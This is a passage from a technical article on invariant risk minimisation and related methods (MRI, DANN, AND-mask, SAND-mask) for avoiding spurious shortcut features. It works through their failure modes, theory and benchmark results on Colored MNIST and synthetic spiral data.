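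Their alternative, MRI, reverses the roles of label and output by requiring the average output given the label to be the same in every environment. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires E[ΦY] to be equal across environments. In the two-bit example, E[ΦY] is a(0.9 − p) + b(p − 0.1), which is independent of p only if a = b. This single linear condition removes colour, and minimising the loss then gives 0.8, the invariant answer.

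Huh and Baidya prove that in linear problems MRI-v1 removes every shortcut if there are more training environments than shortcut dimensions and the environments are varied enough. The proof doesn't assume Gaussian noise or binary labels. But the method does assume that the proportions of labels and the distribution of the invariant features are the same in every environment, so it has the same weakness as conditional DANN when the distribution of an invariant feature within a class differs between environments.

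### Collapse to a constant

A network that always outputs zero and one that predicts from the digit both have zero IRM penalty. The digit predictor has a lower loss, but a large penalty weight λ can still trap training near zero output.

In two-bit Colored MNIST with its original error rates, a digit predictor with a logit of ±a has a derivative of a·(sigmoid(a) − 0.75), and IRM penalises the square of this derivative. The derivative is zero at a = 0 and at a = 1.099, the correct confidence. Between these points its square rises to about 0.004, which gives a penalty of about 41 when λ is 10,000. Moving from zero to the correct confidence would lower the loss by 0.13, but the network would have to pass through that penalty to get there.

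Along this path, the objective has such a hump once λ exceeds about 16, but the digit predictor achieves a lower objective than the predictor that uses both bits only once λ exceeds about 62. Any weight large enough to make the invariant predictor preferable is therefore also large enough to impede a network that starts near zero.

*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* reports informal experiments on Colored MNIST. In the most common failure, the penalty had too much weight, and the network returned the same value for every image and never recovered, so accuracy stayed at 50% in all environments. With too little weight, the network behaved like ERM, with over 80% accuracy in training and about 10% at test. Starting with no penalty and gradually raising its weight gave more than 70% in training and more than 60% at test, although some random seeds still failed. The experiments used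 test accuracy to decide when to stop training.

Huh and Baidya documented the collapse more systematically. They used the original Colored MNIST and a variant in which shape matches the label 90% of the time and colour 100%, 80% and 10% of the time in the two training environments and the test environment. A third dataset consists of wave patterns, in which the coarse wave is the invariant feature and the fine one the shortcut. They also tried a second way of enforcing each constraint, the augmented Lagrangian method. It keeps a running total of past violations and adds a term based on this total to the objective, so the penalty weight can stay around 10. These are the test losses, with accuracies in brackets:

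| Method | Wave patterns | Original Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.16 (50%) | 1.44 (10%) | 0.73 (80%) |
| IRMv1, ordinary penalty | 0.69 (52%) | 0.69 (23%) | 0.69 (52%) |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.51 (77%) | 0.69 (66%) | 0.47 (91%) |
| MRI-v1, ordinary penalty | 0.46 (85%) | 0.66 (63%) | 0.40 (86%) |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.47 (86%) | 0.64 (65%) | 0.29 (90%) |
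| ERM without the shortcut | 0.47 (86%) | 0.58 (74%) | 0.24 (94%) |

On all three datasets, IRMv1 with the ordinary penalty had a loss of log 2 (about 0.69) in both training and testing, the same as a pure guess. Huh and Baidya report that it often drove the network's outputs to zero even when they introduced the penalty only late in training, so the gradual schedule does not reliably prevent the problem. On the original Colored MNIST, the collapsed networks were 73% accurate in training and 23% accurate at test. Their outputs were close to zero, but the signs apparently still followed colour.

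The augmented Lagrangian method recovered much of the lost performance on two datasets. On the original Colored MNIST, it raised accuracy from 23% to 66%, but the test loss was still 0.69. A predictor can still use colour as a shortcut without losing accuracy, because if it gives shape somewhat more weight than colour, it makes the same yes-or-no decisions as one that ignores colour. Huh and Baidya therefore recommend reporting the loss too.

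Sampling error can make the zero predictor the correct solution of the constrained problem. To imitate finite samples, Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the digit indicates the wrong label exactly 25% of the time and changed the rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with equally small changes for colour. No useful predictor then satisfied the constraint exactly, and the single-multiplier version of IRM returned zero for every input. IRMv1 was hardly affected at moderate λ but jumped to the zero predictor when λ became large. Allowing a small violation of the constraint avoids this collapse, and λ should grow only as the amount of data grows. Kamath and colleagues left open how to relax the full constraint in practice.

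### Memorised labels

A network large enough to fit every training label can reduce the IRM penalty to zero without producing a constant output. Under squared loss, each environment's penalty is the square of the average of (Φ − Y)·Φ. If Φ equals Y on every training example, this average is zero in every environment, whichever features the network uses.

Under cross-entropy, the penalty shrinks as the network becomes more confident. An example that the network classifies correctly with a logit of size a contributes −a/(1 + e^a) to the derivative, which is about −0.033 at a = 5 and −0.00045 at a = 10. If every example has a logit of size 10, the squared derivative is about 0.0000002, and even with a λ of 10,000 the penalty is only about 0.002.

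On Colored MNIST, a network that has memorised the randomly flipped labels can have near-zero loss and penalty. The digit predictor also has no penalty, but its loss is 0.56 in each environment. The memorising network therefore has the lower objective at practically any λ, so increasing λ cannot solve the problem.

On a finite training set, the full IRM constraint does not stop a network from relying on spurious features, because the network can give each image its own feature value, leaving no shared values at which to compare environments. This problem should be worst for large networks, which can fit their training data almost perfectly. Lin proposes a Bayesian version of IRM to address overfitting.

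### How much data does IRM need?

Whether IRM is worth its extra difficulty depends on what varies between environments. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared how many examples ERM and IRM need, using a version of IRM that minimises the loss among predictors whose total penalty is at most ε.

If only the distribution of inputs varies and the label's relation to the full input is constant, both methods approach the same correct predictor. For ERM to come within ν of the lowest possible loss, with a probability of failure of at most δ, it is enough to have more than

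(8L²/ν²) · log(2|H|/δ)

examples, where L is the largest possible loss and |H| the number of candidate predictors. For IRM, the 2 in the logarithm becomes a 4, and a further condition involving ε does not depend on |H|. With a million candidates and δ = 5%, the change in the logarithm raises the number by about 4%.

ERM and IRM give different results when an input is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it. In the linear and polynomial models that Ahuja and colleagues consider, ERM then converges to a predictor that uses the shortcut, however much data it has. IRM comes within a distance of √ε of the correct weights with a number of examples that grows as 1/ε², so halving the distance takes 16 times as many examples. The number of environments must also grow with the number of inputs n, as n^p for a polynomial of degree p. With 10 inputs and degree 3, IRM needs on the order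 of 1,000 environments, and few datasets have that many.

The original proof of the linear result was faulty. Ahuja and colleagues have since corrected it and report that the main findings did not change.

They compared IRM with ERM on four versions of Colored MNIST, using between 1,000 and 60,000 training examples and ten runs for each size. In one version, no labels were flipped, so the invariant feature determined the label, and colour was correlated with the label only because of how they selected the images. The two methods performed about equally well on this version. In the other three, colour depended on the label, on whether the label had been flipped, or on both. IRM had fewer test errors in all three, and ERM did not catch up when given more data. But when colour depended on the flips alone, IRM was only slightly better than guessing, with an error rate of 45% compared with 70%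 for ERM.

### Why a stronger penalty can behave erratically

Wang, He and Cui (2026) explain in *From Objectives to What Models Learn* why a good λ is so hard to find. They borrow Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how magnetism appears or vanishes as temperature changes. They treat the weight a model gives to a feature like the strength of a magnet, and λ like the temperature. To predict whether the model keeps the feature, they expand the training objective in powers of the parameters around zero.

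Their simplest model has one feature and two layers, so the feature's total weight is a product of two parameters, β = wθ. Under squared loss, the loss in environment e is a constant minus c_e·β plus ½q_e·β², where c_e is the average of XY and q_e the average of X². Differentiating with respect to IRMv1's multiplier and squaring gives the penalty

c_e²β² − 2c_e q_e β³ + q_e²β⁴.

Because β is a product of two parameters, these terms are of fourth, sixth and eighth order in the parameters. The sixth-order term is negative when c_e and β have the same sign.

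The order of the penalty's leading term matters because the gain from using a feature is second-order in the feature's weight. When that weight is close to zero, a fourth-order penalty is too small to stop the feature from being learned and can only limit how far the weight grows. A penalty with a second-order term can remove the feature at a finite strength. Wang and colleagues find such a term in methods that match the average features across environments. For IRM, they predict that a shortcut shrinks without vanishing at moderate λ, that its weight may rise and fall as λ increases, and that the weight may drop suddenly at high λ.

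The formula is also consistent with the collapse to zero. At small weights its leading term, c_e²β², is as large for an invariant feature as for a shortcut of the same strength, so the penalty pushes both weights towards zero. The penalty distinguishes the two only near β = c_e/q_e, the best weight for environment e, because only an invariant feature can reach this point in all environments at once.

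Wang and colleagues trained two-layer models and ReLU networks on simulated data and found that IRM responded unevenly to λ, as they had predicted. DANN's results varied widely between random seeds. The penalties damaged the stable features earlier with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192.

They suggest estimating which directions vary between environments separately from designing a penalty whose leading terms produce the desired response to λ. In one test, two features were stable only in combination. Second-order and fourth-order penalties both suppressed the shortcut and kept this combination, but the researchers had supplied the correct directions. They acknowledge that observations from a finite number of environments cannot identify these directions without further causal assumptions.

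## How does gradient masking differ, and how did IRM and DANN compare with it?

Gradient masking keeps the ordinary training loss but changes how the network's parameters are updated. At each step it computes a separate gradient for every environment, compares these gradients parameter by parameter, and does not update the parameters on which they disagree. Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020) introduced a simple version called the AND-mask in *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* and compared it with IRM and DANN on an artificial dataset, where neither performed as well as the AND-mask.

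### Averaging as a logical OR

Ordinary training averages the gradients of all examples. Parascandolo and colleagues compare this to a logical OR, because a pattern that helps in environment A or in environment B will show up in the average. They illustrate this with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. A previous owner has drawn arrows over the boards in one and written the solutions by hand in the other. A reader can solve every puzzle in both books by following the arrows in one and the handwriting in the other, but neither trick works in a third book. The rules of chess, unlike these tricks, can be learned from either book alone.

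They call this kind of solution a patchwork. It arises because backpropagation computes each example's gradient separately, and within a single example every pattern that fits the label looks relevant. Which patterns the network learns therefore depends on how training combines the gradients. Averaging them gives the fastest descent on the pooled loss, so it favours whichever patterns are quickest to learn.

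Parascandolo and colleagues define an inconsistency score to measure how much of a patchwork a solution is. They consider moving the parameters away from the solution in any direction that changes the loss in one environment by at most a small amount ε. The score is the largest gap such a move can create between the losses of two environments.

Suppose a model has two parameters and both environments have zero loss at the same point. In environment A, the loss has a curvature of 0.05 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. In environment B, these curvatures are swapped. A move along the first parameter that raises the loss in A by ε raises it in B by 20ε, so the two environments are highly inconsistent. The average curvature is 0.525 along both parameters, the same as if each environment had a curvature of 0.525 along both, so the inconsistency can't be detected from the average.

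The geometric mean does reflect the difference between A and B. It is the square root of the product of the two curvatures, which is 0.22 here but would be 0.525 if the environments were identical. Gradient descent with the geometric mean would therefore move less than half as fast in the directions where A and B differ. In this simple setting, taking the geometric mean of the curvatures is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the gradients for each parameter separately. Parascandolo and colleagues call this a logical AND, since a product is large only if all its factors are.

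### The AND-mask

The geometric mean is awkward to use in practice. It has no meaning when gradients have different signs, and a single zero gradient blocks an update completely. Popular optimisers such as Adam also rescale each parameter's updates, which removes most of the difference in size between the two kinds of mean. Parascandolo and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary average and use only the signs to decide which parameters to update. Write g_e,j for the gradient of parameter j in environment e, and d for the number of environments. The AND-mask updates parameter j only if

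|Σ sign(g_e,j)| ≥ τd,

where the sum runs over the environments and the threshold τ lies between 0 and 1. At τ = 1, all the signs must agree. At τ = 0, every parameter passes and the method is ordinary training.

The following made-up example has four environments and four parameters. The last three columns show the gradient that each rule would use:

| Parameter | Gradients in the four environments | Average | Geometric mean | AND-mask, τ = 1 | AND-mask, τ = 0.4 |
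|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| θ₂ | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| θ₃ | 2.0, 1.5, 1.5, −1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| θ₄ | 3.0, 3.0, −1.0, −1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training treats all four parameters alike. The signs add up to 4, 4, 2 and 0. A threshold of 1 requires all four signs to match, so only θ₁ and θ₂ change, while a threshold of 0.4 also lets θ₃ change, since three of the four environments agree. The geometric mean is undefined for θ₃ and θ₄, so the table treats it as zero by convention. The AND-mask differs from the geometric mean on θ₂, where all the signs match but one environment supplies almost the whole gradient.

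Parascandolo and colleagues prove two properties of the mask. The first is that, if the learning rate is small enough and each step uses all the data, then after k steps the training has visited at least one point where the squared length of the masked gradient is at most of order 1/k. This holds because every parameter that moves does so in a direction that lowers the pooled loss, which cannot fall below zero. But the masked gradient can also be short because the environments disagree about every parameter, so this kind of convergence does not guarantee a good or an invariant solution.

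They also show that the mask reduces noise. If the gradients are independent random numbers centred on zero, averaging them over d environments shrinks the expected squared length of a step in proportion to 1/d. With the mask, it shrinks exponentially, in proportion to 1/cᵈ, where c depends on the threshold and is greater than 1 and at most 2. For τ = 1 and gradients of variance 1, the mask reduces the expected squared step per parameter from 0.25 to 0.09 with four environments. With 16, it reduces it from 0.06 to 0.00002, so patterns on which the environments agree only by chance have almost no effect.

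### A change of path

IRM and DANN change the objective, so a solution that relies on a shortcut may no longer be the best one. The AND-mask keeps the same objective but changes the path training takes through the parameters. The masked gradient is zero wherever the pooled gradient is zero, so a network that has already settled on a shortcut will stay there. The mask can help only by keeping the network from reaching that shortcut, so the starting point matters.

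IRMv1 penalises a single derivative per environment, whereas the AND-mask uses only the sign of each parameter's derivative and doesn't require any derivative to be zero in a particular environment.

The mask also depends on how the network's parameters are defined, whereas IRMv1's penalty depends only on the predictions. Suppose the gradients for two parameters are (1, 0.2) in one environment and (1, −0.2) in the other. The mask blocks the second parameter. If we describe the same model using the scaled sum and difference of the two parameters, the gradients become (0.85, 0.57) and (0.57, 0.85). The signs now agree for both parameters, so the mask blocks neither.

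### The spiral experiment

Parascandolo and colleagues built a dataset in which the invariant feature is hard to learn and the shortcuts are easy. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, with equal probability, and 34 input numbers:

- Two numbers give a point on one of two intertwined spirals. The label determines which spiral, in the same way in every environment.
- The other 32 numbers are shortcuts. Each environment has its own random vector of 32 numbers, which appears unchanged in examples labelled +1 and with all signs reversed in examples labelled −1.

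The training data had 32 environments with 1,280 examples each. The test data had the same spirals, but each example's shortcut numbers were newly drawn and carried no information about its label, so a model that used only the shortcuts would be right half the time.

A linear rule can use the shortcuts to classify every training example correctly, with small weights and a wide margin, whereas separating the spirals takes a complicated curve. Parascandolo and colleagues compared the AND-mask with ordinary networks using common regularisers (dropout, batch normalisation and penalties on large weights), and with DANN and IRM, which received the environment labels.

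They searched at random for good settings, varying the number of hidden layers (three or five), the units per layer (256 or 512), the batch size, the optimiser and the learning rate. For DANN, they trained 100 models, each made of three two-layer networks. For IRM, they used the code published by its inventors and tried penalty weights λ of 10, 100 and 1,000, with up to eight iterations before the penalty took effect. They then repeated the best IRM run and the best AND-mask run 50 times each with different random seeds.

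Only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy. DANN and the ordinary networks did not do significantly better than chance under any settings, so Parascandolo and colleagues did not repeat those runs. They plot IRM's accuracy, which was less than perfect, but do not state a figure.

The AND-mask worked best with a threshold of 1, which requires full agreement between environments, and a penalty on large weights. A short calculation that is not in the paper suggests why full agreement helps. For a logistic model with all weights starting at zero, the gradient for a shortcut input in each environment is minus half the shortcut's value in that environment. These values have random signs, so the chance that all 32 agree is about one in two billion, and the mask blocks practically every shortcut weight. The spiral inputs have the same distribution in every environment, so their gradients agree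 apart from sampling error.

In a deeper network, random initial weights make some units respond to the shortcuts from the start. Parascandolo and colleagues say the penalty on large weights helps suppress these units. They also found it useful to scale up the gradients that remain after masking, to compensate for the updates the mask removes.

They tested the explanation by scrambling the shortcuts to isolate the gradient signal from the spirals, and scrambling the spirals to isolate the signal from the shortcuts. In an untrained network, the ordinary average gradient had a correlation of about 0.4 with the spiral signal, but the shortcut signal was larger. As the threshold rose towards 1, most of the gradient components that the mask kept carried information about the spirals. A reversed mask, which kept only the gradients on which environments disagreed, had the opposite effect.

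### Why the constraints of IRM and DANN do not help

Parascandolo and colleagues say DANN fails because the network can make the environments indistinguishable using shortcuts alone. The way the dataset is constructed supports a stronger conclusion that also covers IRM, although the derivation below is not in their paper.

Write s_e for the shortcut vector of environment e. An example with label y in that environment has the shortcut inputs y·s_e. Now look for a weight vector w that satisfies

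w·s_e = 1 for e = 1, …, 32.

These are 32 linear equations in 32 unknowns. Random Gaussian vectors are linearly independent with probability 1, so there is exactly one solution. If a network computes the score w·x from the shortcut inputs x, the score equals y for every training example in every environment. This single feature meets the requirements of all three methods:

- **ERM:** The score predicts every training label, and multiplying it by a large number brings the loss as close to zero as desired.
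- **DANN:** The score is +1 for half the examples and −1 for the other half in every environment, so a domain classifier can only guess. Within each class, the score is constant, so conditional DANN accepts it as well.
- **IRM:** A score of +1 always means a label of +1, in every environment, so one classifier is optimal everywhere.

In the test data, the score is random and unrelated to the label, so accuracy falls to 50%. No choice of λ or reversal strength can fix this, because the shortcut and the spirals both give almost no loss and almost no penalty. The IRM and DANN objectives therefore do not favour either one, and the network learns whichever is easier.

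This agrees with Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem that, for linear representations, IRM needs more training environments than shortcut dimensions. The spiral dataset has 32 of each, so it is one environment short. With 33 or more environments, no linear score could in general take the same value in all of them, so IRM would have an inconsistency to penalise.

ERM needs far more environments. A linear shortcut rule classifies every training example correctly as long as w·s_e is positive in each environment, even if it doesn't equal 1. By a standard result in geometry, such a rule is certain to exist for up to 32 random vectors in 32 dimensions, and exists with probability exactly one half for 64. A neural network can also combine shortcuts in non-linear ways. When Parascandolo and colleagues increased the number of environments, the ordinary network first learned the spirals at 1,024.

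### Was the comparison fair?

The researchers used test accuracy to guide the experiment. To save computing time, they stopped any run whose training accuracy passed 97% while its test accuracy was below 60%, and then picked the best-performing runs to repeat. The AND-mask's perfect score therefore shows that it can find the spirals, but not that someone without test data would have found the right settings. The stopping rule could also have cut off a method that learned the shortcuts first and the spirals later.

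The searches also differed. The AND-mask's search included penalties on large weights, which gave its most reliable results, but the listed settings for IRM include neither these nor dropout. IRM's search tried penalty weights only up to 1,000, although the regression program in the IRM paper uses the equivalent of 100,000. A wider search might have changed IRM's average accuracy somewhat, but the shortcut would still satisfy IRM's requirement.

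The choice of dataset matters more than any of these details. In the spiral data, the shortcuts point in different directions in different environments, whereas colour in Colored MNIST points in the same direction in both training environments and varies only in reliability.

In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, the AND-mask lets a logistic model learn colour, and faster than the digit. The model has one weight for the digit bit and one for the colour bit, both starting at zero. In both training environments, the first step of gradient descent raises the digit weight in proportion to 0.25. It raises the colour weight in proportion to 0.30 in one environment and 0.40 in the other. The mask keeps both updates because their signs agree across environments.

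The environments' gradients for the colour weight have the same sign until the weight reaches roughly 1.3, the best value for the environment where colour is less reliable. The mask then blocks further increases, but the digit's weight is still only about 0.8 and stays below colour's. Whenever the two bits conflict, the model predicts from colour, as ERM does.

Parascandolo and colleagues acknowledge that they define invariance differently from IRM. In the cow and camel example, IRM needs a second country to detect that the link between cows and grass varies. They argue that one country should be enough if each photograph counts as its own environment, because grass is missing behind 20% of the cows while the cow is always there. They add that this definition is much stricter. If some images labelled "cow" contain no cow, the method might also start to discard the features of cows.

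### Random labels and a video game

Two further experiments used more realistic data but did not include IRM or DANN. Parascandolo and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, after randomising all the labels and treating each photograph as an environment. An ordinary network memorised the random labels, but raising the threshold even slightly quickly prevented this. With the correct labels, both versions learned and generalised to the test set, although accuracy fell as the threshold rose.

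They then randomised only 25% of the labels. The ordinary network memorised the wrong labels, and its test accuracy peaked early and then fell. With a threshold of 0.2, the masked network mostly gave the correct answers for the mislabelled photographs, and its test accuracy rose slowly throughout training. A mask that hinders memorisation might also help IRM, because IRM's penalty vanishes once a network has memorised its labels. These experiments did not combine the two methods.

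The other test used CoinRun, a video game with a newly generated layout and background in each level. A network learned to imitate a skilled player from 1,000 game states in each of 64 levels, and the researchers tested it on 2,000 states from new levels. Keeping a separate gradient for each level was inefficient with software built to average gradients, so they processed one level at a time and masked parameters whose gradients had recently changed sign. After 1,024 trials with and without the mask, the ten best masked runs had a lower test loss than the ten best ordinary runs. The researchers again compared the runs by their results on the test levels.

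### Dead zones

A strict threshold can prevent a network from learning anything. With d environments, the signs of a parameter's gradients can form 2ᵈ patterns, and at τ = 1 the mask allows an update for only two of them. If the signs were random, the mask would block a parameter 87.5% of the time with four environments and 99.997% of the time with 16. Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021), in *SAND-mask*, call the regions where the mask blocks every update dead zones.

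They built two two-dimensional loss surfaces to show the effect. Both surfaces have a shallow minimum in the same corner. In the opposite corner, one has a deep minimum and the other a low peak, so their average has a false minimum there. The AND-mask correctly removed the path into the false minimum, but it also left a large area in which the parameters could not move.

Shahtalebi and colleagues then examined the AND-mask on the spiral data with 20 random seeds for each setting, and found three weaknesses:

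- **Momentum:** Many optimisers continue to move a parameter in the direction of its recent gradients. This carries parameters through dead zones even when the mask has set the current gradient to zero. Without momentum, the AND-mask failed to solve the spirals.
- **Noise:** A tiny gradient counts as much as a large one, so a small disturbance can flip its sign and block the update. Accuracy fell when the researchers added noise to the spiral inputs.
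- **Starting point:** Some random initial weights put parameters in or near a dead zone, and the results varied accordingly.

### SAND-mask

The proposed remedy, SAND-mask (short for "smoothed AND"), replaces the choice between 0 and 1 with a gradual weight that also takes the size of the gradients into account. For each parameter, the weight is

max(0, tanh((A − τ)/σ²)).

A is the absolute value of the average sign, and σ² is the variance of the gradients across environments divided by the square of their mean. The function tanh rises smoothly from 0 towards 1. If the gradients are similar in size, σ² is small and the weight is close to 1 once A exceeds the threshold. If they differ greatly in size, the weight stays low even when all the signs agree. At τ = 1 the formula gives zero for every parameter, so the threshold must be below 1.

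With a threshold of 0.4, SAND-mask gives the four parameters in the earlier table weights of 1.00, 0.26, 0.07 and 0. Like the geometric mean, it reduces the update of θ₂, where one environment dominates. It also keeps a small part of the update of θ₃, so that parameter can still change.

On the spirals, however, SAND-mask did worse than the method it was meant to improve. Shahtalebi and colleagues used 16 environments, held out each in turn, and tried 20 random settings with three seeds each. They chose the settings either by accuracy in the training environments or by accuracy in the test environment. DANN was not part of this comparison. These are the average test accuracies in per cent:

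| Method | Settings chosen on training environments | Settings chosen on test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 45.8 | 94.2 |
| IRM | 54.7 | 89.0 |
| AND-mask | 88.0 | 97.3 |
| SAND-mask | 49.2 | 91.1 |

The second column seems to contradict the original experiment, in which ordinary networks stayed at chance level. Luck is a likely explanation. If all examples in a held-out environment share one shortcut vector, as in the original training data, a linear shortcut rule classifies either all of them correctly or none. In the detailed results, ERM's entry for one environment is 33.3% with an error of 27.2, exactly what one run at 100% and two at 0% would produce. Among 20 settings, at least one will almost certainly score well by luck, and choosing by test accuracy will select it.

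The results were different when environment 0 was the test environment. ERM, IRM and SAND-mask scored between 49% and 56% under either way of choosing settings, and the AND-mask reached only 53% and 64%. This may be because environment 0 had newly drawn shortcuts for every example, like the original test data, so no shortcut rule could succeed by luck. If so, the other 15 tests were easier than the original experiment, because their training data included an environment where the shortcuts did not work. The AND-mask still did much better than the others in those 15 tests, scoring above 97% in 11 of them when settings were chosen on the training environments.

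Shahtalebi and colleagues also report results for Colored MNIST that include IRM and both forms of DANN. They took the figures for the older methods from published results and ran the two masks in the same set-up. The hardest case uses the original training and test environments, and the middle columns give its test accuracy. The last column is the average when each of the three environments serves as the test in turn, with settings chosen on the test environment:

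| Method | Hardest case, settings chosen on training environments | Hardest case, settings chosen on test environment | Average of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 28.7 | 57.8 |
| IRM | 10.2 | 58.5 | 67.7 |
| DANN | 10.0 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Conditional DANN | 10.2 | 33.8 | 59.5 |
| AND-mask | 10.0 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| SAND-mask | 10.3 | 31.6 | 62.3 |

Every method relied on colour when the settings were chosen without test data. With test data, IRM was far ahead in the hardest case, and the masks scored close to ERM, as the two-bit calculation predicts for the AND-mask. SAND-mask also takes gradient size into account, but this makes little difference because gradients of 0.30 and 0.40 are similar enough to pass almost in full at a threshold of 0.9.

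SAND-mask's higher average comes mainly from the test environment where colour matches the label 90% of the time. It scored 79.9% there, compared with 71.9% for the AND-mask. Shape alone allows at most 75% accuracy, so the network must have used colour to some extent. Shahtalebi and colleagues claim an improvement of about 6% on Colored MNIST and a lead of 15% over the AND-mask. In their own averages, SAND-mask leads the AND-mask by at most 3.7 points and scores 5.4 points below IRM. On the larger image benchmarks, neither mask had a higher average than ERM.

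They point out another limitation of both masks. A mask adds no penalty to the objective, so as long as some training loss remains, training continues to reduce it, even after the network has found the invariant features.

### Other ways of using gradient agreement

Shahtalebi and colleagues describe two methods that, like IRM with its penalty, make agreement between gradients part of the objective. Koyama and Yamaguchi penalise the variance of the gradients between environments, and Shi and colleagues reward a large inner product, which is high when the gradients of two environments point in a similar direction. An inner product combines all parameters into one number. For the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) it is zero, although the environments agree completely about the first parameter. Parascandolo and colleagues give this loss of detail as a reason to compare signs one parameter at a time.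 They also note that comparing every pair of gradients takes a lot of computation as the number of gradients grows.

Research in this area continued in 2025 with *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* and *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, preprint, August 2026) uses sign agreement to decide which weights to remove from a trained network, while keeping the weights themselves frozen. About every 100 steps, the method computes the gradients for each environment and compares their signs for every pair of environments. It then becomes more likely to keep weights whose gradients agree and to remove those whose gradients conflict.

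Unlike the AND-mask, this method can act on a network that has already learned a shortcut, because it deletes weights instead of blocking their updates. On five image benchmarks, removing 20% or 40% of the weights raised average accuracy in unseen environments only slightly, from 65.7% for the full network to 65.9%. Sazdar and colleagues list lower averages for IRM (62.5%) and DANN (63.1%), but they took those figures from earlier work and trained the ERM network themselves, so the results are not directly comparable.

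*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) applies a soft mask to the gradients of a language model trained on a larger model's written reasoning. The larger model rewrites each problem as four questions with the same logical structure, one each in mathematics, medicine, law and science, and these subjects serve as the environments. The mask multiplies each parameter's average gradient by exp(−τV), where V is the variance of that parameter's gradients across the four subjects and τ, set to 0.5, controls the strength of the mask.

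On one reasoning benchmark with unfamiliar problems, the reported accuracies were 65.1% for ordinary training, 69.1% for IRM, 71.4% for SAND-mask and 79.4% for the new method. Most of the gain seems to come from the rewritten problems, because training on all four subjects without a mask gave 75.1%. Replacing the soft mask with an AND-mask gave 77.3%. The comparison did not include DANN.

These results need independent confirmation. Switching to the AND-mask lowered accuracy by exactly 2.1 points on each of three benchmarks, and another change lowered it by exactly 3.2 points on each, even though the main results varied by half a point or more between runs. The formula also depends on the scale of the gradients. At τ = 0.5, the gradients of a single parameter must have a standard deviation of about 0.46 across subjects for the mask to reduce its update by 10%. Gradients for individual weights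 in a large model are usually far smaller, so the mask would do almost nothing unless the software rescales the gradients first.

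## How many environments are needed, and who labels them?

IRM can remove a shortcut only if the shortcut's relation to the label varies between the training environments. Ten environments that are nearly alike can therefore be less useful than two that differ a lot. Many datasets lack environment labels, so researchers have tried to infer environments from the data or to treat every example as its own environment.

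### How different must the environments be?

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, measured how IRMv1 depends on the gap between two Colored MNIST environments in how often colour matches the label. They varied the gap but kept the average match rate at 80%, for example by using rates of 75% and 85%. Because the average stayed fixed, colour always predicted the training labels better than shape did.

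IRMv1 had a higher test accuracy than ERM whenever there was a gap. It did better than guessing once the gap reached 5 percentage points, and with wide gaps its accuracy came close to the 70.6% achieved by a network trained on greyscale images. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports the same tendency for text classification.

The IRMv1 penalty on a predictor that uses colour grows with the square of the gap, so halving the gap requires a λ four times as large. In a two-bit version of this experiment, the digit predictor has a lower objective than the predictor that uses both bits once λ exceeds about 0.78/gap², which is 78 for a gap of 10 points and 310 for a gap of 5. Choe and colleagues set λ to 10,000, which by this calculation should be enough for a gap of one point. Their networks needed a wider gap, so the size of λ was not the only obstacle.

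They also increased the number of environments while keeping the range fixed, with colour matching the label between 70% and 90% of the time. The middle column here follows from their set-up:

| Training environments | Average gap between two environments | IRMv1 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 points | 70.1% |
| 3 | 13 points | 69.6% |
| 5 | 10 points | 68.3% |
| 10 | 8 points | 68.4% |

Accuracy fell slightly with more environments. Choe and colleagues suggest that the smaller average gap may be the reason. Each environment also contained fewer images, because they divided the same 50,000 among more environments.

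Another test made the invariant feature, shape, slightly unstable by flipping more labels in one environment than in the other. Colour matched the label 80% and 90% of the time, as in the original. IRMv1's accuracy was 70.4% when the shares of flipped labels differed by 5 percentage points, compared with 66.2% when they were equal. At a difference of 10 points, shape varied as much as colour, and accuracy was about 50%. With larger differences, accuracy fell towards ERM's level. IRMv1 thus seems to rely on whichever feature varies less, even if neither is perfectly stable.

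IRM's benefit also depended on how well shape predicted the label. When colour matched the label only 55% and 65% of the time, IRMv1 scored 71.6%, the same as the greyscale network, while ERM scored 61.6%. With no flipped labels, ERM scored 92.7% and IRMv1 91.0%, although IRMv1 trained for 20 times as many steps as usual. Shape then determines the label, so IRM's constraint does not exclude a predictor that also uses colour.

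### Several shortcuts at once

With one shortcut, a single gap describes how much the environments differ. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, define a diversity parameter γ for data with many shortcuts. For each value x of the invariant features, they calculate how far the average of shortcut j differs between environments:

Δ_j(x) = max over e of E_e[S_j | x] − min over e of E_e[S_j | x],

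where S_j is the value of the shortcut. They take the largest Δ_j at each x, and γ is the square root of the average of its square.

A large γ does not guarantee that the environments expose every shortcut. In the earlier example of grass and sky, with means of 2 and 1 in one country and 1 and 2 in the other, each background varied but their sum looked invariant. Zhou and colleagues detect such cases with the matrix

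F = Σ (μ_e − μ_e′)(μ_e − μ_e′)ᵀ,

where μ_e lists the strength of each shortcut in environment e, and the sum runs over all pairs of environments. The smallest eigenvalue of F measures variation in the direction that varies least. With the two countries it is 0, and a third country where both means are 2 raises it to 1.

To cover every shortcut, this test needs at least one more environment than there are shortcut dimensions, the same number as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem. Kamath and colleagues mention a related condition from the original IRM paper, that having enough environments in "general position" guarantees success in a linear setting. This condition excludes coincidences like the one between grass and sky.

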